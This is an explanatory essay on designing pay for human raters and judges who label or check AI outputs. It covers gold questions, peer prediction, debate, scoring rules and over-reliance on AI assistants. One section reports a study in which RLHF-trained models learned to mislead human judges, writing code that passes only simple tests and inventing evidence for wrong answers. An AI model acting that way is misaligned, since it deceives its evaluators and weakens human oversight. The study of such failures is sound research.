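The test is good at catching skimmers, but it gives careful raters a reason to check some items less carefully. A rater who was careful on only four items in five, reaching 85% accuracy, would save $80 worth of time and lose about $50 in expected bonus. A rater who cared only about money would do best by checking about 82% of the items carefully.

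Adding gold questions can make this worse. Suppose half of the 800 items were gold and the pass mark were 320 out of 400. A rater with 90% accuracy would fail less than once in ten million attempts. That margin is much larger than the rater needs, so the most profitable policy would now be to check only about 74% of the items carefully, for an accuracy of about 83%. The employer would have to raise the pass mark to restore the earlier level of effort.

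Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. A little more effort raises a rater's chance of a bonus by an amount that follows a bell-shaped curve centred close to the pass mark. The curve becomes taller and narrower as n grows. A rater keeps adding effort until the increase in the expected bonus is not worth the extra effort, and so stops just above the pass mark, by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n).

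A rater who stays that close to the mark always runs some risk of failing through bad luck. The variance of the pass-or-fail result, and so of the bonus, therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. This holds even when the company sets the pass mark and bonus to get exactly the effort it wants. Using 400 gold questions instead of 40 would cut the variance to about a quarter. If raters never adjusted their effort, the variance would shrink exponentially and almost vanish.

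Variance costs the company money because it has to compensate raters for the risk. A linear contract, which pays a little for each correct gold answer, lowers this cost. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that the company's loss under such a contract shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no other kind of contract makes it shrink at a faster rate. But the company must be able to lower base pay to offset the bonuses. In the 800-item example, a bonus of $40 for each correct gold answer would give even a skimmer $1,040 in bonuses, which is more than the company could recover from $400 of base pay.

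All of this assumes that raters know the pass mark and can estimate their chances of reaching it well. The proofreaders found fewer typos when they had to find exactly five, which suggests that people sometimes settle for a target they can see. Raters who don't know the pass mark can't aim just above it, though nervous ones may do too much or give up.

### Two gold questions on Prolific

Liu and colleagues tested their gold questions on 90 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person saw nine prompts, each with two AI answers, and chose the safer answer. Two of the nine were gold questions, which looked like the others for 45 of the people. For the rest, the гold questions also contained an instruction to select a particular response, a common way to catch people who don't read survey questions. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by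 getting both gold questions right.

Among people with the realistic gold, those who got both items right scored 92.2% on the other seven, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The realistic gold separated good raters from poor ones better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. This makes sense, since someone can follow an instruction without comparing the answers. But with 45 people in each group and only seven scored items per person, the 4-point difference between these gaps could easily be due to chance.

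The experiment can't show that a bonus keeps raters careful, because everyone was offered the same one and there was no unpaid group for comparison. Nine items are also too few for anyone's attention to wear out. The seven ordinary items were fairly easy too, because the researchers had kept only pairs on which a reward model gave the preferred answer a probability above 90%. People who got the two easy questions right also tended to get the other seven right, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have been better on close pairs, which a developer would most like to know.

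Two gold questions would be a poor basis for pay. A rater who tossed a coin would win the bonus a quarter of the time, and one who was right 90% of the time would miss it about one time in five. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred.

### The trouble with easy gold

Liu and colleagues require known-answer questions in preference labelling to have nearly certain answers and to closely resemble the ordinary items, much the same criteria as for other crowdwork. If the answers were uncertain, careful raters would lose money for having an unusual opinion.

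The researchers find such questions by scoring all the unlabelled pairs with a reward model and keeping those on which it is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the recorded label in over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. GPT-4 labelled one of the six, UltraFeedback, so a match there only means that two AI models made the same choice.

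The two criteria conflict. In a dataset like PKU, where most pairs are close, a pair with an obvious winner stands out to raters. A rater could choose the obvious winner whenever there is one, guess on everything else, and still pass almost any gold test. The labels on the close comparisons, where the developer most needs a human opinion, would then be guesses.

Very easy gold items can also miss raters who read everything superficially. For the two gold items on Prolific, a reward model put the probability of the preferred answer above 0.9999. If the effort formula is right, a rater at half effort would still get about 99% of such items right and would have a two-in-three chance of a perfect score on 40 of them. Pairs on which nine careful raters in ten agree would be much better at catching this rater, since half effort would lower accuracy on them from 90% to 75%. However, careful raters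 would also get one in ten of these pairs wrong, so the pass mark would have to allow for that.

Liu and colleagues also describe a different kind of carelessness, in which a rater reads some pairs properly and guesses at random on the rest. The easiest gold questions are best at catching this, because a random guess is wrong half the time however obvious the answer is. An employer would therefore need some idea of how its raters are careless before choosing gold questions.

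If the reward model has learned to favour long answers, the long answer will be worse in some of the pairs it is most confident about. A careful rater who notices this and chooses the shorter answer loses the bonus, and with visible gold they would learn to choose the long one next time. Their labels may then train the next reward model. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts filter the shortlist, which would remove the worst cases, but the experts would still be choosing among pairs the model had picked.

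*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a way to make test pairs without a reward model. Each pair has one answer from a strong AI model and one from a weaker model, and raters who usually prefer the stronger model's answers count as more reliable. The method is meant for filtering labels from ordinary users, who aren't paid. It would be unfair to dock anyone's pay over a single pair, because the weaker model will sometimes write the better answer, but a rater's choices over many pairs might indicate how reliable they are.

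### Asking the same rater twice

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes using repeated items, which need no right answer, to measure how careful a rater is. The chance that the rater's two labels match is

(1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

where η is the share of pairs the rater treats carefully and δ measures how unsettled a careful rater's own preferences are. A careful rater contradicts their earlier choice with probability δ/2, while a careless one does so half the time.

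In its simulations of contracts, the paper sets δ at 0.02. A fully careful rater would then repeat 99% of their choices, and one who was careful on half the pairs would repeat about 75%. Comparing a rater's choices with an expert's reveals much less about the rater's care. On pairs where careful people split 80–20, a fully careful rater would agree with a careful expert 68% of the time and a half-careful one 59%. For a rater who was careful 90% of the time, one repeated pair would give about as much statistical information, by the paper's measure, as 30 of these expert checks.

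This advantage depends on people having stable preferences, and the evidence on that is discouraging. In the retest described earlier, people made the same choice only 68% of the time after three days. If they were always careful, δ was 0.64 and a repeated pair would be no more informative than an expert's opinion on an 80–20 pair. If instead their preferences were perfectly stable, they were careful on only 36% of the pairs. Both cases produce the same match rate, so an employer can't use it to tell which is true.

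Repeated questions also fail to catch raters who follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer. This may be tolerable when repeats are only a private check on quality, but a bonus for consistency would reward raters for adopting such a rule, which is quicker and more consistent than thinking. The researchers tested their contracts only in simulations built on existing preference data. Careless raters in those simulations guess at random, so this problem could not come up.

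### Paying raters to agree with one another

An employer without known correct labels could instead pay raters for matching a colleague, but this can reward them for guessing the popular choice. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs. A rater who prefers the shorter answer in a particular pair will take that as a sign that others may too, and might lower their estimate of the chance that a colleague chose the longer one from 70% to 56%. That is still more than half, so the rater is more likely to be paid if they choose the longer answer.

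Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes meant to fix this. In the original scheme, from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the system converts each rater's choice into a forecast of another rater's choice and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. In the example, a report of "shorter" becomes a 56% forecast that the other rater chose the longer answer, and a report of "longer" becomes a 76% forecast, the figure consistent with the other two. If the payment is $1 minus the square of the forecast's error, a rater who prefers the shorter answer expects about 75 cents for saying so and 71 cents for saying "longer". Raters therefore expect to earn the most by reporting honestly, as long as the other raters do too.

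However, reading both answers and reporting honestly doesn't pay much better than not reading. An honest rater would average 79.8 cents, compared with 78.6 cents for one who always said "longer". If careful reading takes 50 cents' worth of time, the employer would have to multiply these payments by about 42 to make it worthwhile, then take most of the money back through a fixed charge. And if everyone said "longer" without reading, each would earn 94 cents. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes this as a general weakness of peer prediction: raters who all give uninformative reports can earn at least as much as raters who tell the truth.

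The employer and the raters must also agree on the starting figures, here 70%, 76% and 56%. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls this assumption the biggest barrier to using the method in practice. It proves that a large and varied pool of participants can make up for disagreement about the figures, but it applies the method to AI models rather than paid raters.

The peer truth serum is simpler. It pays for a match, and pays more when few people were expected to give that answer. If payments are proportional to one divided by the expected share, a match on "longer" earns $1.43 and a match on "shorter" earns $3.33. Someone who prefers the shorter answer would expect $1.47 for saying so and $0.80 for saying "longer". *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested this scheme on people and reported that it corrected biases the workers shared and raised accuracy by up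 to 80%. The researchers could measure accuracy only because the tasks had right answers. Raters who secretly agreed to say "shorter" every time would earn more than honest ones.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, gets the expected shares from the raters. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted, and raters also earn something for good predictions. If 40% choose the shorter answer when the typical prediction was 30%, the people who chose it gain, even though they are in the minority. This works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do, so they expect the group to underestimate it. However, the scheme needs many raters for every pair, and each must give a prediction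 as well as a label.

In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 social and financial schemes, including a version of the Bayesian truth serum, with paid workers who analysed the content of a website. Accuracy improved when workers had to think in advance about how their peers would respond and a bonus depended on it. Most of the other schemes had weak effects. The bonus was only 3 cents on top of 30, so thinking about other people's answers may have helped more than the money did. Doing so could make workers read a question more closely when it has a right answer, but on a matter of taste it could just as well lead them to report the average opinion instead of their own.

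### Newer schemes for comparisons and rankings

Researchers have since designed payment schemes for the kinds of judgment that RLHF uses. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) pay for comparisons with a bonus and a penalty. In outline, a rater who says that answer A beats answer B gains money if a second rater prefers A to a third answer, C, and loses money if another rater prefers B to C. If A is better than B, raters should prefer A to C more often than they prefer B to C, so honest answers earn more on average. Raters who always choose whichever answer comes first earn nothing, because the bonus and the penalty cancel out. The scheme relies on raters broadly agreeing on how answers rank, which is doubtful when half of them like brief answers and half like thorough ones.

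Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, show that simply paying raters for agreement can work when they rank several items. Each rater earns more the more pairs they put in the same order as a randomly chosen colleague. If raters have no reason to favour any item before reading it, and each sees a noisy version of the same true order, an honest comparison is always more likely to match the colleague's than not. AI answers rarely meet the first condition. A rater can see at a glance which answer is longest, and if colleagues are known to like long answers, the rater will be tempted to rank it higher to match them.

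A pass mark creates a further problem, because a scheme that makes honesty pay best on average may not make it the best way to reach a fixed score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that no existing method had this stronger property without strong assumptions, and designed one that has it for questions with two possible answers. The 2026 ranking scheme also has it, under its own conditions. The property is useful to employers, who often prefer a single bonus to hundreds of tiny payments.

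None of these newer schemes has been tested with raters who were paid under it. The two by Chen and her colleagues have been tested on artificial data and on data people had produced for other purposes, including a survey of sushi preferences. Such tests can show that honest labels would have earned more than altered ones, but not whether raters would understand or believe a page of rules about bonuses and penalties.

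Employers can also make agreement scores fairer without a new payment scheme. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating which answer raters really prefer and estimating how reliable each rater is, so raters who happen to get many ambiguous pairs aren't at a disadvantage to those who get easy ones. But a careful rater with unusual tastes would still look unreliable, and the method would miss any drift shared by all the raters.

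Gold questions protect against that kind of drift, at least on easy items. Goel and Faltings (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, consider gold a stronger incentive than agreement but think giving it to every worker is inefficient. In their scheme, only a few workers answer gold questions, and the system scores everyone else against workers whose accuracy it has already estimated. This would save money on preference labelling, but the few gold questions would still have to come from pairs with obvious answers.

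### Raters who want to steer the model

Some raters may care so much about the result that they misreport their preferences to pull the finished model towards their own views. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with this problem. Standard RLHF is vulnerable to it because, as earlier work showed, it combines labels much as a Borda count combines votes. In a Borda count, a candidate gets points for every rival ranked below it, so voters can help their favourite by dishonestly ranking its strongest rival last.

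One way to discourage lying is to tie raters' influence to their accuracy. Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan proposed a system that gradually works out which labeller is most accurate and adjusts how much each person's labels count, so that raters who lie lose influence. Another is to change how training combines the labels, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this protection involves a trade-off with the quality of the final model. The danger may also be limited. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that raters can manipulate the outcome by exaggerating how strongly they prefer an answer, but that they gain nothing by lying in the limiting case where they can only say which answer wins.

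Deliberate steering of the model is probably a minor problem with most paid raters. Someone who earns $15 an hour from an anonymous client has little to gain by it, and anyone who wants to steer the model has to read the answers first. A mechanism that keeps attentive raters honest does not help with raters who have stopped reading the answers.

### When an AI suggests the label

Many labelling tools now show raters an AI's suggestion, which they can accept or correct. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that paying for accuracy becomes more expensive as the suggestions improve. When few suggestions are wrong, a rater who accepts them all is nearly always right, so checking hardly raises their score. If the company pays for each correct answer, the pay needed to keep raters checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of suggestions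 that are wrong. With a pass mark or a bonus for agreement, the required pay may rise more slowly, but still without limit as p approaches zero.

Suppose, as before, that careful checking costs a rater 50 cents' worth of time per item and catches 90% of wrong suggestions, and that 5% of items are gold. The bonus for a correct gold answer must then be about $111 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and about $1,111 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

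As a remedy, Yin, Su and Li propose deliberately planting wrong suggestions, in what they call sentinel tasks, and paying a bonus only for correcting those. If 5% of items are sentinels, a bonus of about $11 is enough, however accurate the AI is otherwise. Raters must not be able to tell planted mistakes from natural ones, so the researchers suggest reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Planting mistakes is fairly easy when a suggestion can be plainly wrong, as with a false date. To plant a wrong preference, a company would again have to choose a pair with an obvious winner.

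## Paid judges who check AI answers for errors

Paying raters to correct planted mistakes works only if they can find that kind of mistake. A false date is easy to check, but some raters judge work they could not have produced themselves, such as a computer program or an answer about contract law. A model's training can also make its errors harder to see.

### How training can hide errors

RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve of, so it can reward a convincing wrong answer as much as a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens, using two language models that were small for the time. One answered questions about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve assigned problems.

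The researchers paid people to judge the models' work from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers to the questions. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run tests they wrote themselves. Judges earned $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For a verdict on a program given with full confidence, they earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. The difference was smaller when they said they were less sure.

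| Work and training signal | Wrong work accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF | Wrong verdicts overall, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, trained on human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Answers, trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, trained to pass two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

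RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of the models' work more often. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because people used the full three minutes to check answers both before and after RLHF. After RLHF, they also spent slightly longer checking programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

Training made errors in the programs harder to find. In a pilot, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Its code also became more tangled, so people relied more on their tests and less on reading the code. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. On the reading questions, the model got better at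 inventing evidence and at defending a wrong answer without contradicting itself.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, people's acceptance of wrong work rose much less, so the problem came from training on imperfect stand-ins for correctness. Haste can't be the whole explanation, because the people who judged similar arguments had no time limit. If raters check only the obvious things, their labels can teach a model to get those right, and its remaining errors will be harder for the next raters to catch.

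### What a bonus buys when errors are hard to see

The experiment shows that people with money at stake can try as hard as before and still do worse. Everyone in it could earn more by being right, so it doesn't show how they would have done on a flat fee.

A bonus for accuracy works only if careful checking makes judges more accurate, and care helps less when errors are hidden. In the earlier example, careful checking raised accuracy from 65% to 90%, and the bonus for each correct gold answer had to be at least $40. If the errors were so well hidden that the same care raised accuracy only to 70%, the bonus would have to be at least $200.

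Judges may sometimes do worse by reading an answer than by ignoring it. After the model had trained on human judgments of similar arguments, judges were right about its answers only 41.5% of the time. At that rate they would earn about $2.12 an answer, compared with $2.25 for tossing a coin. A larger bonus would have given them more reason to study the misleading argument.

The evaluators might have done better with more time, even though more money could not have helped. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit. At an ordinary reading speed, a passage of that length takes about 15 minutes, five times what the evaluators had. A bonus doesn't give people more time to read, which is a problem for any employer who rewards accuracy while cutting the minutes allowed for each item.

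### Judges who hear both sides

A second expert can also help the judge by looking for errors. In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which the judge hears from one expert, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people played the experts, and most were members of a university debating team. They argued about science fiction stories that the judges could not read, apart from short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer. The judges were paid by the hour. They were also scored on accuracy and honest confidence, but the score affected only their place on a leaderboard.

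In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions but had AI models do the arguing. Their judges, who earned a flat $35 an hour, including during training, were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. The researchers began with 30 judges and kept 21, dropping those who disagreed most with the others or gave poor explanations. Both studies show that judges on hourly wages can do well, but neither varied pay, so they don't show whether a bonus would have made the judges better.

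Debate judges still made mistakes that look like carelessness. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in human debates, about two dozen in all. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round. The researchers suggested requiring an extra round or giving judges a stronger incentive to be correct. Requiring an extra round is cheaper and doesn't depend on how judges respond to money.

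More recent studies looked at harder subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. It also describes a benefit on related subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is not evidence of an improvement. The gains in both papers are relative to judges' beliefs before they saw the arguments, and don't measure the effect of higher pay.

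Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, varied the financial incentive. They paid 192 people £18.16 to answer four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot that answered three of the four correctly. Half of the participants knew they might earn another £6. Knowing this had no significant effect on their accuracy, how far they trusted the chatbot or how well their confidence matched their results.

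However, the £6 bonus depended on whether an AI model could gain ten percentage points in accuracy on 72 other questions by imitating how the participant questioned the chatbot. Nobody earned it, and participants who wanted it had little idea what to do differently. With 96 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed an improvement of several points.

A direct bonus for accuracy would have rewarded participants for accepting every chatbot answer without checking. They would have been right 75% of the time that way, compared with 71% after talking to the chatbot and 55% on their own. Reading arguments for both answers first helped when the chatbot was wrong, but didn't raise accuracy overall.

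### Paying for honest confidence

Judges are more useful if they report their confidence along with their verdict, because the employer can then send doubtful cases to someone else. Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts on AI debates that judges had given with less than 75% confidence. That left 65% of the questions, and judges had answered 94% of those correctly. But filtering verdicts this way works only if judges report their confidence honestly.

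A proper scoring rule is a formula under which people expect to score highest by reporting what they really believe. Michael and colleagues used

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the answer that turned out to be correct, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The best possible score is 0. Suppose a judge leans towards one answer and has an 80% chance of being right. Ignoring the charge for extra rounds, the judge can expect these scores:

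| Confidence reported | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60% | −0.74 | −1.32 | −0.85 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.92 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |

A judge who is 80% sure does best by reporting 80%, because exaggerating gains a little when the judge is right and loses a lot when the judge is wrong. The rule also rewards learning more. If hearing another round would make the judge 95% sure, their average score would rise from −0.72 to −0.29, before a deduction of 0.05 for the extra round.

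An employer could pay judges $5 plus their score in dollars. A judge who is 80% sure would then average $4.28 by reporting 80%, compared with $4.08 by claiming 95%. But a judge who reported 50% without reading anything would always get $4.00, only 28 cents less than the average for the judge who worked to become 80% sure and reported it honestly. If that work takes 50 cents' worth of time, the employer must nearly double the weight of the score to make the work worth doing.

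The pay rule for judging programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment rewarded judges for overstating their confidence. A judge who thought a program was as likely to be right as wrong would average $5 by claiming full confidence in either verdict, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by saying they were unsure. The researchers acknowledged that this wasn't a proper scoring rule and said they had wanted to discourage people from choosing "unsure". Even so, when judges accepted wrong programs from the model after RLHF, they mostly claimed 75% confidence. Either they hadn't worked out that claiming 100% would pay more on average, or they preferred to be honest.

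Judges can also misunderstand a good scoring rule. During training, Khan and colleagues showed judges a score based on a quadratic rule, which also gives judges the best expected score when they report their true confidence. Many judges thought they could maximise it by always reporting the highest possible confidence. The researchers removed the score, told judges to aim for accurate confidence, and had them spend an hour or two on a game that teaches this. In the debates that followed, judges tended to be slightly underconfident.

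Wanting a high score was not enough for the judges in Michael and colleagues' study either. They averaged −1.24 in consultancies with human experts, and would have scored higher by reporting 50% at the start and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of this. The rest came from being too sure of wrong answers. Judges can lose bonus pay for this overconfidence, but they may need practice to correct it.

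### Accepting an AI assistant's verdict

A rater with an AI assistant can save effort by agreeing with it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can be the sensible choice even for someone who knows they would do better alone. In their model, a person who cares only about pay and effort accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − λ / (γ + β)

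Here λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and working it out takes a penny's worth of effort. A person who would be right 85% of the time should accept the AI's answer as long as the AI is right at least 68% of the time. Doubling the reward to 12 pence raises that threshold to 77%. Paying more for accuracy therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the threshold stays below 85% as long as working out the answer takes effort.

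Holstein and colleagues tried paying for independent work instead. They gave 180 people 30 distorted photographs to classify with an AI's help, under a five-minute limit. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen to work alone. A third earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 6 more if they had worked alone on a photograph where the AI's confidence was low. Participants in each group could earn at most £1.80.

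The bonus aimed at the AI's doubtful cases reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The bonus that applied to every case led people to pursue the reward over accuracy, as the model would predict. If working alone takes effort that a rater values at one penny and gives an 85% chance of being right, it is worth a net 4.1 pence under that scheme, while accepting even a perfect AI's answer is worth only 3 pence. Employers who pay raters to disagree with an AI, or to ignore it, will therefore get disagreement even where the AI was right.

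Fact-checking is closer to what raters do. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant had already researched each sentence, and people saw different parts of its work. The main results cover the 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was lowest.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the assistant was right | When it was wrong |
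|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus its reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is an estimate based on the others in its row and the assistant's own accuracy of 60.5%. People who saw the verdict gained about 15 percentage points when it was right but lost slightly more when it was wrong, despite several warnings that it could mislead them. Those who saw only the evidence had to reach their own conclusion.

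Jain and colleagues then offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Without the assistant, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With search results and quotations, accuracy was 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. People took longer over each sentence when they could earn the bonus, but those who saw the assistant's verdict still followed it too often when it was wrong.

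The only encouraging result came from people working without the assistant, whose accuracy on the sentences it had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Those sentences were also harder for people. The increase was only just statistically significant, and it was one of several comparisons.

The 80% pass mark may have been too high to motivate many raters. They rated about 14 sentences an hour, and someone who was right 68% of the time would pass on 14 sentences only about one time in eight. Improving to 74% would raise that chance to about one in four, so the improvement was worth roughly eight minutes' pay. A smaller reward for each correct rating might have worked better.

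Practice seems to have improved accuracy more than the bonus did. People from the same pool checked the full set of sentences in a later round, and their unaided accuracy was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first. Some of this gain may have come from weaker raters dropping out. By the later round, the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the assistant's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. An employer who tests an assistant on new raters could therefore keep using it long after it has started to make them less accurate.

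Money has reduced reliance on AI in other experiments, including a 2023 study of higher pay for performance by Helena Vasconcelos and others, which Jain and colleagues cite. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with no money at stake answered about 7% of questions correctly when AI advice was available and 27% when it was not. Putting money at stake made people ask for advice less often and override it more, which raised their accuracy. The money made no meaningful difference to people who had no AI to consult.

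A bonus may help people use what they already know, which would reconcile these findings. Someone who would have got the answer right without the AI needs only a reason to trust their own judgment. A fact-checker shown a plausible verdict with reasons and quotations has to find new information to overturn it, and wanting the bonus does little to make that easier.

### Handing the work to a chatbot

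Raters can also use an AI that their employer didn't provide. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise the abstracts of research papers. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that detected machine-written text. They noted that workers can earn more by using one, since it lets them complete more tasks, but they did not set out to measure how pay affects the practice. Summarising is also unusually easy to hand over to an AI, so the figure may not apply to rating.

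Raters paid per task can earn more per hour by using a chatbot, because it saves time. A bonus for accuracy can also encourage them to use one if it checks more accurately than they do. On Jain and colleagues' full set of sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average person in the first round. A rater who copied the verdicts of a model that accurate would score at least 80% on 14 sentences about three times in four, while a typical person working honestly would do so a little over one time in four. The employer would be paying the copying rater a bonus for work it could have got more cheaply from the model.

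Gold questions won't expose raters who consult a chatbot if the chatbot answers those questions correctly. On the other items, the employer loses the independent human judgment it wanted. On the 280 sentences where DeepMind's fact-checker was least certain, the majority verdict of several human raters scored 71.3%, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. If those raters had all consulted the same model, their majority verdict would mostly have repeated its mistakes, and their agreement would have made the wrong answers look reliable.

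Wen and colleagues screened their judges and made it less convenient to use a chatbot. They hired 20 people to judge programs, had each check ten programs as a trial, and kept only ten of the people. Those they dropped included people whose evaluations read like ChatGPT's and people who wrote careless tests. The researchers also disabled copying on the page so that judges couldn't paste a program into a chatbot. Judges could easily get around this by photographing the screen with a phone, but that takes time, and with a ten-minute limit, reading the program may have been easier.
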